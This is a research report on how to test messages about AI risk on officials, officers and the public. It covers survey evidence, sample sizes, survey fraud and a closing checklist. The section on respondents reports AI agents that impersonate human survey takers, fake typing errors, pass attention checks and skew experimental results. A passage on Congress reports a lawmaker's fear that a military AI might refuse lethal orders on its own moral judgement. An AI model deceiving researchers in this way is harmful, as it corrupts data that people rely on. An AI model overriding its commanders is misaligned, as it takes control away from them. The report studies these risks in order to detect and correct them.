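People who favour a national-security message often argue that it will persuade the people who draft laws or command troops. A poll of 1,000 adults includes almost no such people, so it can't test this argument. Researchers have surveyed local politicians, congressional staff and military officers about AI and run a few experiments on them, but none of these studies appears to have tested a warning that an AI system could escape human control.

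### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed survey of American officials is now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The non-profit CivicPulse drew random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents.

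The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two parties' increases after adjusting for officials' other characteristics. Different officials answered each year, and the survey can't show whether ChatGPT caused the change.

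The parties disagreed more about how to respond to AI than about what it would do. Democrats were more supportive of most of the policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Most officials (56%) already expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely. Telling Republican officials only that AI is dangerous may therefore leave the disagreement over policy unaddressed.

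In a small experiment within the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's effect on the country up to that year on a five-point scale. Those who had read the reminder gave answers that were 0.12 points more positive on average (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), so it may have had no effect. The reminder didn't mention any danger, so the result is only weak evidence of how officials would respond to warnings.

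No later wave appears to have been published. Just over half of these officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and many have probably learned a lot since 2023.

### Congress and the federal government

Newer surveys have polled people in Washington, but they measured existing opinions rather than reactions to messages. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "key opinion formers" between February and April 2026. Of these, 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies. They may have had very different rules in mind, from limits on children's chatbots to tests for dangerous models. Only 10% chose business relations with China, but this doesn't show that respondents would reject the race argument, since someone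 can want to beat China without wanting more rules for trade with it.

Congressional aides of both parties gave almost the same answers in a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse. According to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation, and 37% wanted only federal regulation. As in the Inquire poll, the word "reasonable" probably raised support. HillFaith also reports that 77% of Republican women supported the combination, but it gives no sample size, so this could be 10 women out of 13.

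The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of congressional aides at 12,000 and their average age at 27. In Pew's June poll, people under 30 were much less likely than older people to consider American leadership in AI very important. A message about the AI race that would suit a 65-year-old senator may first reach a much younger adviser, who may find it less persuasive.

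In an April survey of senior staff, Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, compared with 43% for protections for children online. The survey preceded the Hugging Face break-in and the midterm elections. Still, a message could persuade an aide that a law is needed but not that it can pass, so a test on staff should measure both beliefs.

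*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable at which John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a moral conclusion. This is a fear of losing control, but its most obvious remedy is a more obedient military AI, which is not what most safety campaigners are asking for. Anyone testing a loss-of-control message on defence-minded officials should therefore ask those officials what they want done about the danger.

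None of these surveys randomly assigned messages, so the claim that attaching the word "China" to a proposal leads to action in Washington remains untested on policymakers there.

### Officers and cadets

Experiments with military officers have mostly tested whether they trust AI as a tool. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The experiment randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including those below. The trust scale runs from 0 to 1.

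| Feature of the technology | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths | Fewest civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Some human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
| China or Russia also uses it | Saudi Arabia also uses it | No clear effect |

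The experiment in the last row comes closest to testing China-competition framing on officers, and its results don't support that framing. But it measured only trust, and an officer might distrust a technology and still want the United States to build it because China has.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but American regulation raised trust almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result for autonomy comes closest to a loss-of-control message, but it concerns independence that commanders choose to give a system, not independence that a system gains by escaping human control.

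Lushenko's *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, reports more than 800 ratings from a convenience sample of almost 100 senior officers. We learn much less about officers in general from nine ratings by one officer than from one rating by each of nine officers. A month later, nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities took the same kind of survey. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, so a result from one rank may not apply to another.

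*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment on how future officers respond to advice. In May 2025, the researchers asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

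Cadets identifying aircraft changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Perhaps a warning based on a documented test would also persuade officers better than one that relies on the speaker's title, but identifying aircraft is very different from judging a warning about AI.

The cadets also worried more about the dangers of AI than a group of young, university-educated members of the public. The score for worry (those who agreed minus those who disagreed) seems to be 36 for the cadets and 16 for the public. But the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison partly by arguing that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is a fair defence of the aircraft results, but not of the results on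 worry, because the difference there could easily reflect three years of news about AI.

### Do officials respond like the public?

If officials respond to messages as the public does, campaigners can rely on public experiments, which are much cheaper. In a 2022 paper, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined this by collecting experiments run on both ordinary citizens and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the analysis in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. After a correction for the number of tests, the treatment affected the two groups significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%).

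Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on foreign policy. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences", such as differences in age, sex and education, rather than to expertise. Before he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between elite and public opinion was as low as 0.38 in one year. After the adjustment, it was at least 0.76 in every year. The responses of members of the public who resemble officers should therefore predict officers' responses to a message better than the national average does.

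The main limit of the 12% figure is that most of the treatments didn't clearly move anyone. If a message has no effect on either group, the effects match, but that isn't evidence that the groups would respond alike to a message that works. Guntermann and Lenz found only 28 treatments that significantly moved the public, and in 12 of these (43%) elites responded significantly differently. The 43% is probably too high, because selecting treatments with significant effects on the public favours those whose effects were exaggerated by chance, which also exaggerates the gap between the public and elites. But many of the elite samples were small, so real differences could have gone undetected.

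*The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025) finds that legislators learn and use information much as the public does, but that legislative institutions and processes seem to help them base their votes on accurate beliefs about policy. A message's effect in a survey may therefore disappear once a bill has gone through hearings and staff briefings. In five experiments by the political scientist Curtis Bram, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

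None of this research was about AI catastrophe. It supports using experiments on the public to choose which messages to test on officials, but not to replace those tests.

### A test for small groups

Surveys can sometimes reach enough officials for an experiment. If Penta had shown a warning to a random half of its 2,060 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would have been about 4 percentage points. Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass 2025* (2025) combines five surveys of senior congressional staff from a single year. Adding an experiment to a survey like these is probably the cheapest option. For narrower groups, such as the staff of the armed services committees or one year's students at a war college, 100 or 200 people is a more realistic target.

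Recruitment works better through an institution that people already deal with. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% took part. That was a far higher share than in the earlier email survey of machine-learning researchers. The invitation should mention emerging technology rather than AI catastrophe, so that people worried about AI aren't especially likely to accept.

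With so few people, it would be better to compare one loss-of-control warning with a neutral text than to test all five framings at once. Everyone would read both texts. For example, each person could read one text about mandatory testing and another about incident reporting, and rate their support for each policy. Researchers would randomise which policy came with the warning and which text came first. Comparing each person's two ratings removes much of the variation due to people's general attitudes to regulation.

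The answers in the local officials' experiment imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 on a five-point scale. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers and n is the number of people, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × 1.25 × √(2(1 − r) / n).

The table assumes a correlation of 0.6. The other columns show what happens if half the people read the warning and half read the neutral text.

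| Respondents | Two groups, share who support a policy | Two groups, five-point scale | Everyone reads both, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±20 points | ±0.49 | ±0.22 |
| 200 | ±14 points | ±0.35 | ±0.15 |

A paired test with 200 people would probably detect an effect of about 0.25 points, the size of the effect that extinction headlines had on the public's beliefs, but a test with two groups of 100 would usually miss it. Effects on policy views tend to be smaller, so a null result from 100 officers would be weak evidence that a message had failed. In a paired test, the first text may influence the answer to the second, so the researchers should also compare people's first answers alone, although this is less precise.

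The same credible expert should deliver both texts. Officers may listen to a retired general or a former cyber commander, but testing whether the warning works better from a general than from a scientist would take four groups. With 50 people in each, the margin of error for that comparison would be about 28 points, so it is better left to a larger public experiment.

Besides support for each policy, the researchers should measure something that takes effort, such as requesting a 20-minute briefing, because many people who say they would sign a petition never do. They should offer the briefing after people read the first text and before they read the second. If 20% of those who read the neutral text asked for a briefing, the margin of error on the difference between the texts would be about 11 points with 200 people in total. Some people might request a briefing to argue, so the researchers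 should ask what they want to discuss. The researchers must also provide the briefings people request.

Researchers need to protect confidentiality more carefully than in a public poll, because an aide's party, committee and job title can be enough to identify them. People who sign up for the briefing should do so on a separate form that records only their name and which text they read first. The researchers should publish totals rather than results for small subgroups, and promise in the invitation that no employer or commander will see individual answers. They should also ask serving officers about types of safeguard instead of named bills, so that nobody has to take sides in a party dispute.

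Several institutions could run the same test and combine their results. With 200 people at each of three war colleges, the margin of error for the paired comparison would fall to about 0.09 points.

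## Checking whether a result will hold outside the survey

A claim that one AI message beats another can be wrong because the test measured the wrong thing, included too few people or showed the message in conditions that voters never encounter. It makes sense to first check what the test measured, because a large sample can't make up for measuring the wrong thing.

### What the test measured

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after about three minutes of reading and answering questions. Wilson concludes that influencing people's views of these risks is "highly tractable".

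Each of the 100 participants read one of four texts, such as a summary of experts' warnings or a story about humans gradually losing control of AI. They then said whether the text had made them less concerned, slightly more, moderately more or much more concerned, or had not changed their concern. No control group read an unrelated text, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern anyway. Participants also judged their own change of mind just after reading a text with an obvious purpose, and three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned". Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family. The 79% may mostly show that people found the texts reasonable.

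Wilson assigned the texts at random, which makes comparing them fairer, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate impact on concern. Here, that number measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people's views.

A better pilot would ask everyone how concerned they are now, including a group that had read about something else. A pilot that asks the same people before and after still needs that group. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a Harvard paper in which an average of 23% of answers changed when a survey repeated a question moments later. A campaign could therefore report that a fifth of viewers changed their answers after its video, even if the video persuaded nobody.

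Many testers ask people to rate how convincing a message is. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that such ratings identified the more effective message in only 58% of cases, not significantly better than chance. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites this review when it criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on ratings to judge how politically persuasive one of its models was.

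Defenders of ratings point out that people who rate a message highly also tend to change their minds more. This is often true, but it doesn't show that the higher-rated message is the better one. In this invented example, two people read each message:

| Message | Ratings | Changes in support | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 6 | +3 and +1 | 7 | +2 |
| B | 7 and 5 | +4 and +2 | 6 | +3 |

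For each message, the person who rated it higher changed their view more. But message B persuades more than message A, even though A has the higher average rating. A campaigner who relied on ratings would therefore pick the less persuasive one.

This is a reason to be careful with the MaxDiff result that put jobs first and extinction last. The result can still identify a sentence that people dislike, such as the one about the AI therapist, but it doesn't show which theme would win the most support for a law.

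Professional judgement is no substitute for an experiment either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, including marijuana and student debt, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Of the practitioners, 91% were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance, and experienced practitioners and issue experts had no real advantage. Consultants are unlikely to predict any better on AI, which is newer to voters.

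The outcome measured should also match what the campaign needs people to do. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* identified several persuasive messages about climate change, but none of them increased donations to environmental causes. A message that raises support for AI testing may likewise fail to get people to call their senators.

### How many people it takes

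Suppose that about half the public supports a policy, and a researcher wants to know whether message A raises support 3 points more than message B. By convention, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). The number of people who must read each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the sample.

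Showing that a message works better on Republicans than on Democrats takes far more people than showing that it works overall. If the parties are equally large, the researcher has only half the sample for estimating the effect on each party, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a 3-point difference between the effects on the two parties therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a 3-point overall effect, or about 17,400 in the message group and as many in the control group.

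| Difference to detect | People per message, comparing two messages | People per group, comparing the effects on two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 1,570 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 6,270 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 17,400 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 156,800 |

Few tests of AI messages come close to these numbers. If Social Change Lab's British trial had about 430 people per message, it could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. Battiston and colleagues' experiment on warnings about jobs had roughly 2,850 people per group across three countries, enough to detect differences of about 4 points.

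A common mistake is to say a message worked on Republicans but not on Democrats because only the Republican effect was significant. Suppose the effect was 5 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the Republican effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a margin of error of almost 6, so there is no good evidence that the parties responded differently.

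Researchers can use smaller samples if they ask about the policy both before and after the message, because people's earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, used this design to test whether it matters who people think wrote a message. They calculated that 1,500 people, or 500 for each of three authorship conditions, could detect a 3-point difference on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone could move a little without crossing the midpoint, so a 3-point difference doesn't mean that 3% of people changed sides. Asking first may, however, reveal the purpose of the test or make people stick to their original answer.

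In the same experiment, support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points after people read the messages. Everyone read a persuasive message, so this figure has the same weakness as Wilson's 79%, although it measures support more directly. The comparison between authorship conditions doesn't have this problem because it was randomised.

### The best of many messages

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 real ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested in 146 experiments. Most of the tests measured how likely people said they were to vote for a candidate. The effects below are on that measure, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

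| Elections | People per ad | Average effect | Standard deviation of the ads' true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

These figures are a useful benchmark for AI messages. A group that claims its message moved voters by 10 points may have tested it on people who knew very little about the issue, or it may have been lucky.

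As with the Blue Rose videos, the winner among many messages has usually had more luck than average, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose that 20 messages have effects like those in the second row, averaging 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. The campaign tests each on 500 people with a yes-or-no question. Even with a huge control group, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points to each result. On average, the highest of 20 random draws is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured effect will be around

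1.2 + 1.87 × √(0.5² + 2.2²) ≈ 5.4 points.

But only about 5% of the variation between the results is real (0.5² / (0.5² + 2.2²)), so the winner's true effect will average about 1.4 points (1.2 + 0.05 × 4.2). The campaign would think the message was four times as powerful as it really was.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* shows why a message that does well in one test should be tested again. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found that a message appealing to reciprocity increased people's intentions to follow health advice. About two weeks later, they repeated the test under nearly identical conditions and found no significant effect. They thought the first result might have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime. In either case, a campaign would need to know that the retest failed.

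Large gaps between messages are also suspect because they are unusual. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. On average, the choice made little difference. AI messages might differ more, because the choice between AI framings isn't one of the standard choices they describe and a framing can also introduce new facts.

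Small differences can still be worth finding. Ads in the archive of campaign ads were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average, a difference that could decide a close election if millions of people saw the ad. But a campaign needs a big enough test to tell which ad is better.

### Exposure, rival messages and time

Survey respondents have to read or watch the message, but voters can skip it, and those who don't may be the ones who already agree. Chen and colleagues paid for an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a persuasive chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 users, but only 73 of them (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

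In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, a video of a teacher and conversations with a chatbot each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college tuition by about 13 points. Five weeks later, the effect was about 5 points. When measured by the average of three related questions, a little over half of the effect remained, so how fast a message's effect seems to fade depends partly on the measure.

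Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how well such effects would carry over to YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. The median answer was that the real effect would be about 14% of the one in the survey. Applied to the effect after five weeks, this gives

5 × 0.14 = 0.7 points.

The experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so the effect outside the survey could be anywhere from 0.05 to 3 points. Practitioners' poor record at predicting persuasion is another reason not to treat the 14% as a measurement. It is still a better starting point than assuming the whole effect will survive. An ad that people can skip would probably do worse.

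Voters also hear opposing arguments. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of many experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails reduces support about as much as evidence that it works increases it. If opponents of mandatory testing can say that tests miss dangerous behaviour, a safety message that raised support when tested alone might have no effect in a debate. According to the review, existing studies can't show how large these effects are when several messages compete.

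A tester can check whether a safety message still works when people also see the opponents' reply by using four groups. One sees the safety message, one sees the reply, one sees both and one sees neither. If the message raises support by 5 points on its own and by 4 when people also see the reply, it holds up. If it raises support by 5 points on its own but has no effect alongside the reply, the campaign needs an answer to the reply before it buys advertising. The reply should be one that opponents use, such as the argument about China, rather than a weak version written by the campaign.

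News can change a result too. A test run before the Hugging Face break-in may underestimate how well a warning about AI escaping control works now, and a test run in the week after a major incident may overestimate how well such a warning will work a year later.

The ads that work best also change from one election to another. Hewitt and colleagues examined whether features such as a negative tone, an angry mood or a particular kind of speaker predicted an ad's effect. In 39 comparisons across elections, they found only one consistent, significant result, which was that pushier ads did more to improve opinions of candidates in both sets of 2020 races. Those ads didn't consistently win more votes. A rule like "lead with children" might therefore hold in one campaign but not the next. However, the researchers also found that when other studies tested ads about policies twice, six months apart,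 the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

### Who answered

Most message tests use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for money. Probability panels recruit people from a random sample of home addresses. In *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, Dutwin (2026) repeats an industry webinar's estimate that 40% of interviews on non-probability panels in 2025 were likely fraudulent. Most of the fraud came from click farms, where low-paid workers fill in surveys in bulk. Dutwin runs a probability panel, which is a commercial reason to stress the problem. The webinar's figure also seems too rough to use to correct survey results.

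People who answer at random make a message look less effective than it is. If 40% of each group did so, a real effect of 5 points would appear as 3. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair by making these respondents equally likely to be in each group, but it doesn't correct the underestimate.

AI respondents could do the opposite. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an AI agent answered surveys while playing people of different ages, incomes and parties. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and made plausible typing mistakes. The agent used o4-mini, and much stronger models have since been released.

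The agent also inferred what an experiment was testing. In one classic study, people read about a possible American military strike on a country that was or wasn't a democracy. In a later replication, human respondents' support for a strike was 9 points lower when the country was a democracy. The AI respondents' support was 34 points lower, which exaggerated the effect the researchers were looking for. If 5% of a sample were such agents, they would add more than a point to the apparent effect (0.05 × 25), a serious error in a study trying to detect a 3-point effect. The distortion was only about 3 points in a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, so the size of the problem varies between studies.

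Biased AI respondents can also distort polls. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, and calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. So few could do this because the race was very close. The same number would barely change a finding that 80% of voters want AI safety rules.

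In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel that checks identities and tracks members over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

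Prolific is also the source of the best evidence on how common AI respondents are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a company-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms as probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggested that they came from older kinds of bots rather than chatbots. Westwood notes that outsiders can't check the detection tool. The study also used people with good approval ratings, so a campaign that recruits anyone available could get worse data.

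That study appeared in April 2026, and its findings may already be out of date. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, although combining clues from the agents' behaviour worked better. It is also worth taking the simpler precaution of asking respondents whether they are using AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that could operate a web browser often admitted they were AI and declined to answer surveys meant for humans. Asking won't stop someone who has told an agent to lie, however.

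The most useful questions about a message test are which panel supplied the respondents, how many of them the researchers removed, and whether the researchers set the removal rules beforehand and applied them to every group.

### Who paid, and what they left out

Hewitt and colleagues write that campaigns keep the vast majority of their experiments private. An advocacy group can do the same and publish only its successes. Suppose that a message has no effect and the group tests it 20 times. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the group's favour, so the chance of at least one is

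1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

A reader who sees only that one test can't notice the problem. The archive of campaign ads is valuable because it includes every test that the firm Swayable ran for these campaigns, so the campaigns couldn't hide their failures. A group that publishes one AI result should say how many messages it tested and how many times it tested them, and it should preferably record its plan before testing.

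A sponsor's interest in a result is a reason to check it more carefully, but not to dismiss it. Swayable sells message tests, and several of its staff helped write the article on the archive. The article suggests that campaigns could usefully spend more than 10% of their media budgets on experiments, which suits the company, but the researchers analysed all the data and registered their main analyses in advance. A poll is more worrying when the sponsor is secret, as in the Inquire poll of Iowa and Ohio, or when the wording favours the sponsor's side.

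Small differences in wording can change a poll's results, as in the polls on the race with China, so readers need the full questionnaire rather than a press release. If a group won't release its questions, its percentages are of little use. The questionnaire can also settle disputes, such as ITIF's complaint that Blue Rose had primed its respondents.

### What the midterms add

Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on messages before the November 2026 midterm elections. The results don't necessarily settle which message works, even though the ads ran in real campaigns and rivals responded to them.

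The first difficulty is the content of the ads. A group that cares about AI can buy an ad about immigration or the cost of living that never mentions AI. If its candidate wins, we learn something about the group's influence but nothing about how voters respond to AI messages. Even an ad that mentions AI may combine children's safety, jobs and electricity bills in thirty seconds. Anyone who cites a race as proof that a framing works should be able to quote the ad and say how many voters saw it.

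Groups also choose where to advertise. They may back candidates who are already likely to win, or save their money for close races. They may use a message about China in a conservative district and a message about children in a suburban district. If the suburban candidate wins more easily, the reason could be the district, the candidate, the party's national result or the size of the budget rather than the message.

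Even random assignment wouldn't have helped much, because there are too few races. Suppose that researchers had assigned two AI framings to districts by chance, that one framing raised a candidate's vote by 0.3 points more than the other, and that election results typically differed from forecasts by 4 points for unrelated reasons. The number of races needed for each framing would be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 4² / 0.3² ≈ 2,800.

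The House of Representatives has 435 seats. The average ad in 2020 races below the presidential level moved votes by only 1.2 points in a survey, and probably moved real votes much less, so a difference of 0.3 points is also a generous assumption.

Election results also can't show that voters cared about AI. Far fewer voters ranked AI as a top issue than the cost of living, so a candidate who promised AI safeguards and lower prices could have won because of the promise on prices. Asking about AI in exit polls would help a little, but people may name an issue because their preferred candidate talked about it.

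The campaigns probably have better evidence in their own files. Swayable, one of several ad-testing companies, tested ads for Democratic candidates in every Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. If groups tested AI ads the same way in 2026, those experiments could compare framings much more directly than the vote counts can. Both sides could now help most by publishing every experiment, including the failures, with the text of each ad.

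### A one-page checklist

| Check | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did the test measure support for a specific policy, or an action? | It reports only ratings, general worry or people's own account of how they changed. |
| Control group | What did similar people say without the message? | Everyone saw a persuasive message. |
| Fair comparison | Did the messages differ only in framing? | The speaker, policy or evidence changed too. |
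| Sample size | Were there about 4,360 people per message for a 3-point difference? | The report gives no group sizes or margins of error. |
| Party differences | Did the researchers test the gap between the parties' effects? | The effect was significant in one party and not in the other, and the report stops there. |
| Number of messages | How many did they test, and did they retest the winner on new people? | The report describes only the best message. |
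| Exposure | Would people see the message if they could skip it? | The report applies the survey effect to the whole electorate. |
| Rival messages | Does the effect survive the opponents' usual reply? | The only opposing message is weak, or there is none. |
| Time | Did the researchers ask again weeks later, and has major news intervened? | They asked once, just after people saw the message. |
| Respondents | Which panel did they use, and how did they check for fraud and AI agents? | The source is "an online survey" with no further details. |
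| Sponsor and wording | Who paid, and can you read every question in order? | The sponsor is secret, or only a summary is available. |
| Election claims | What did the ad say, who saw it and what else differed? | The only evidence is that the candidate won. |
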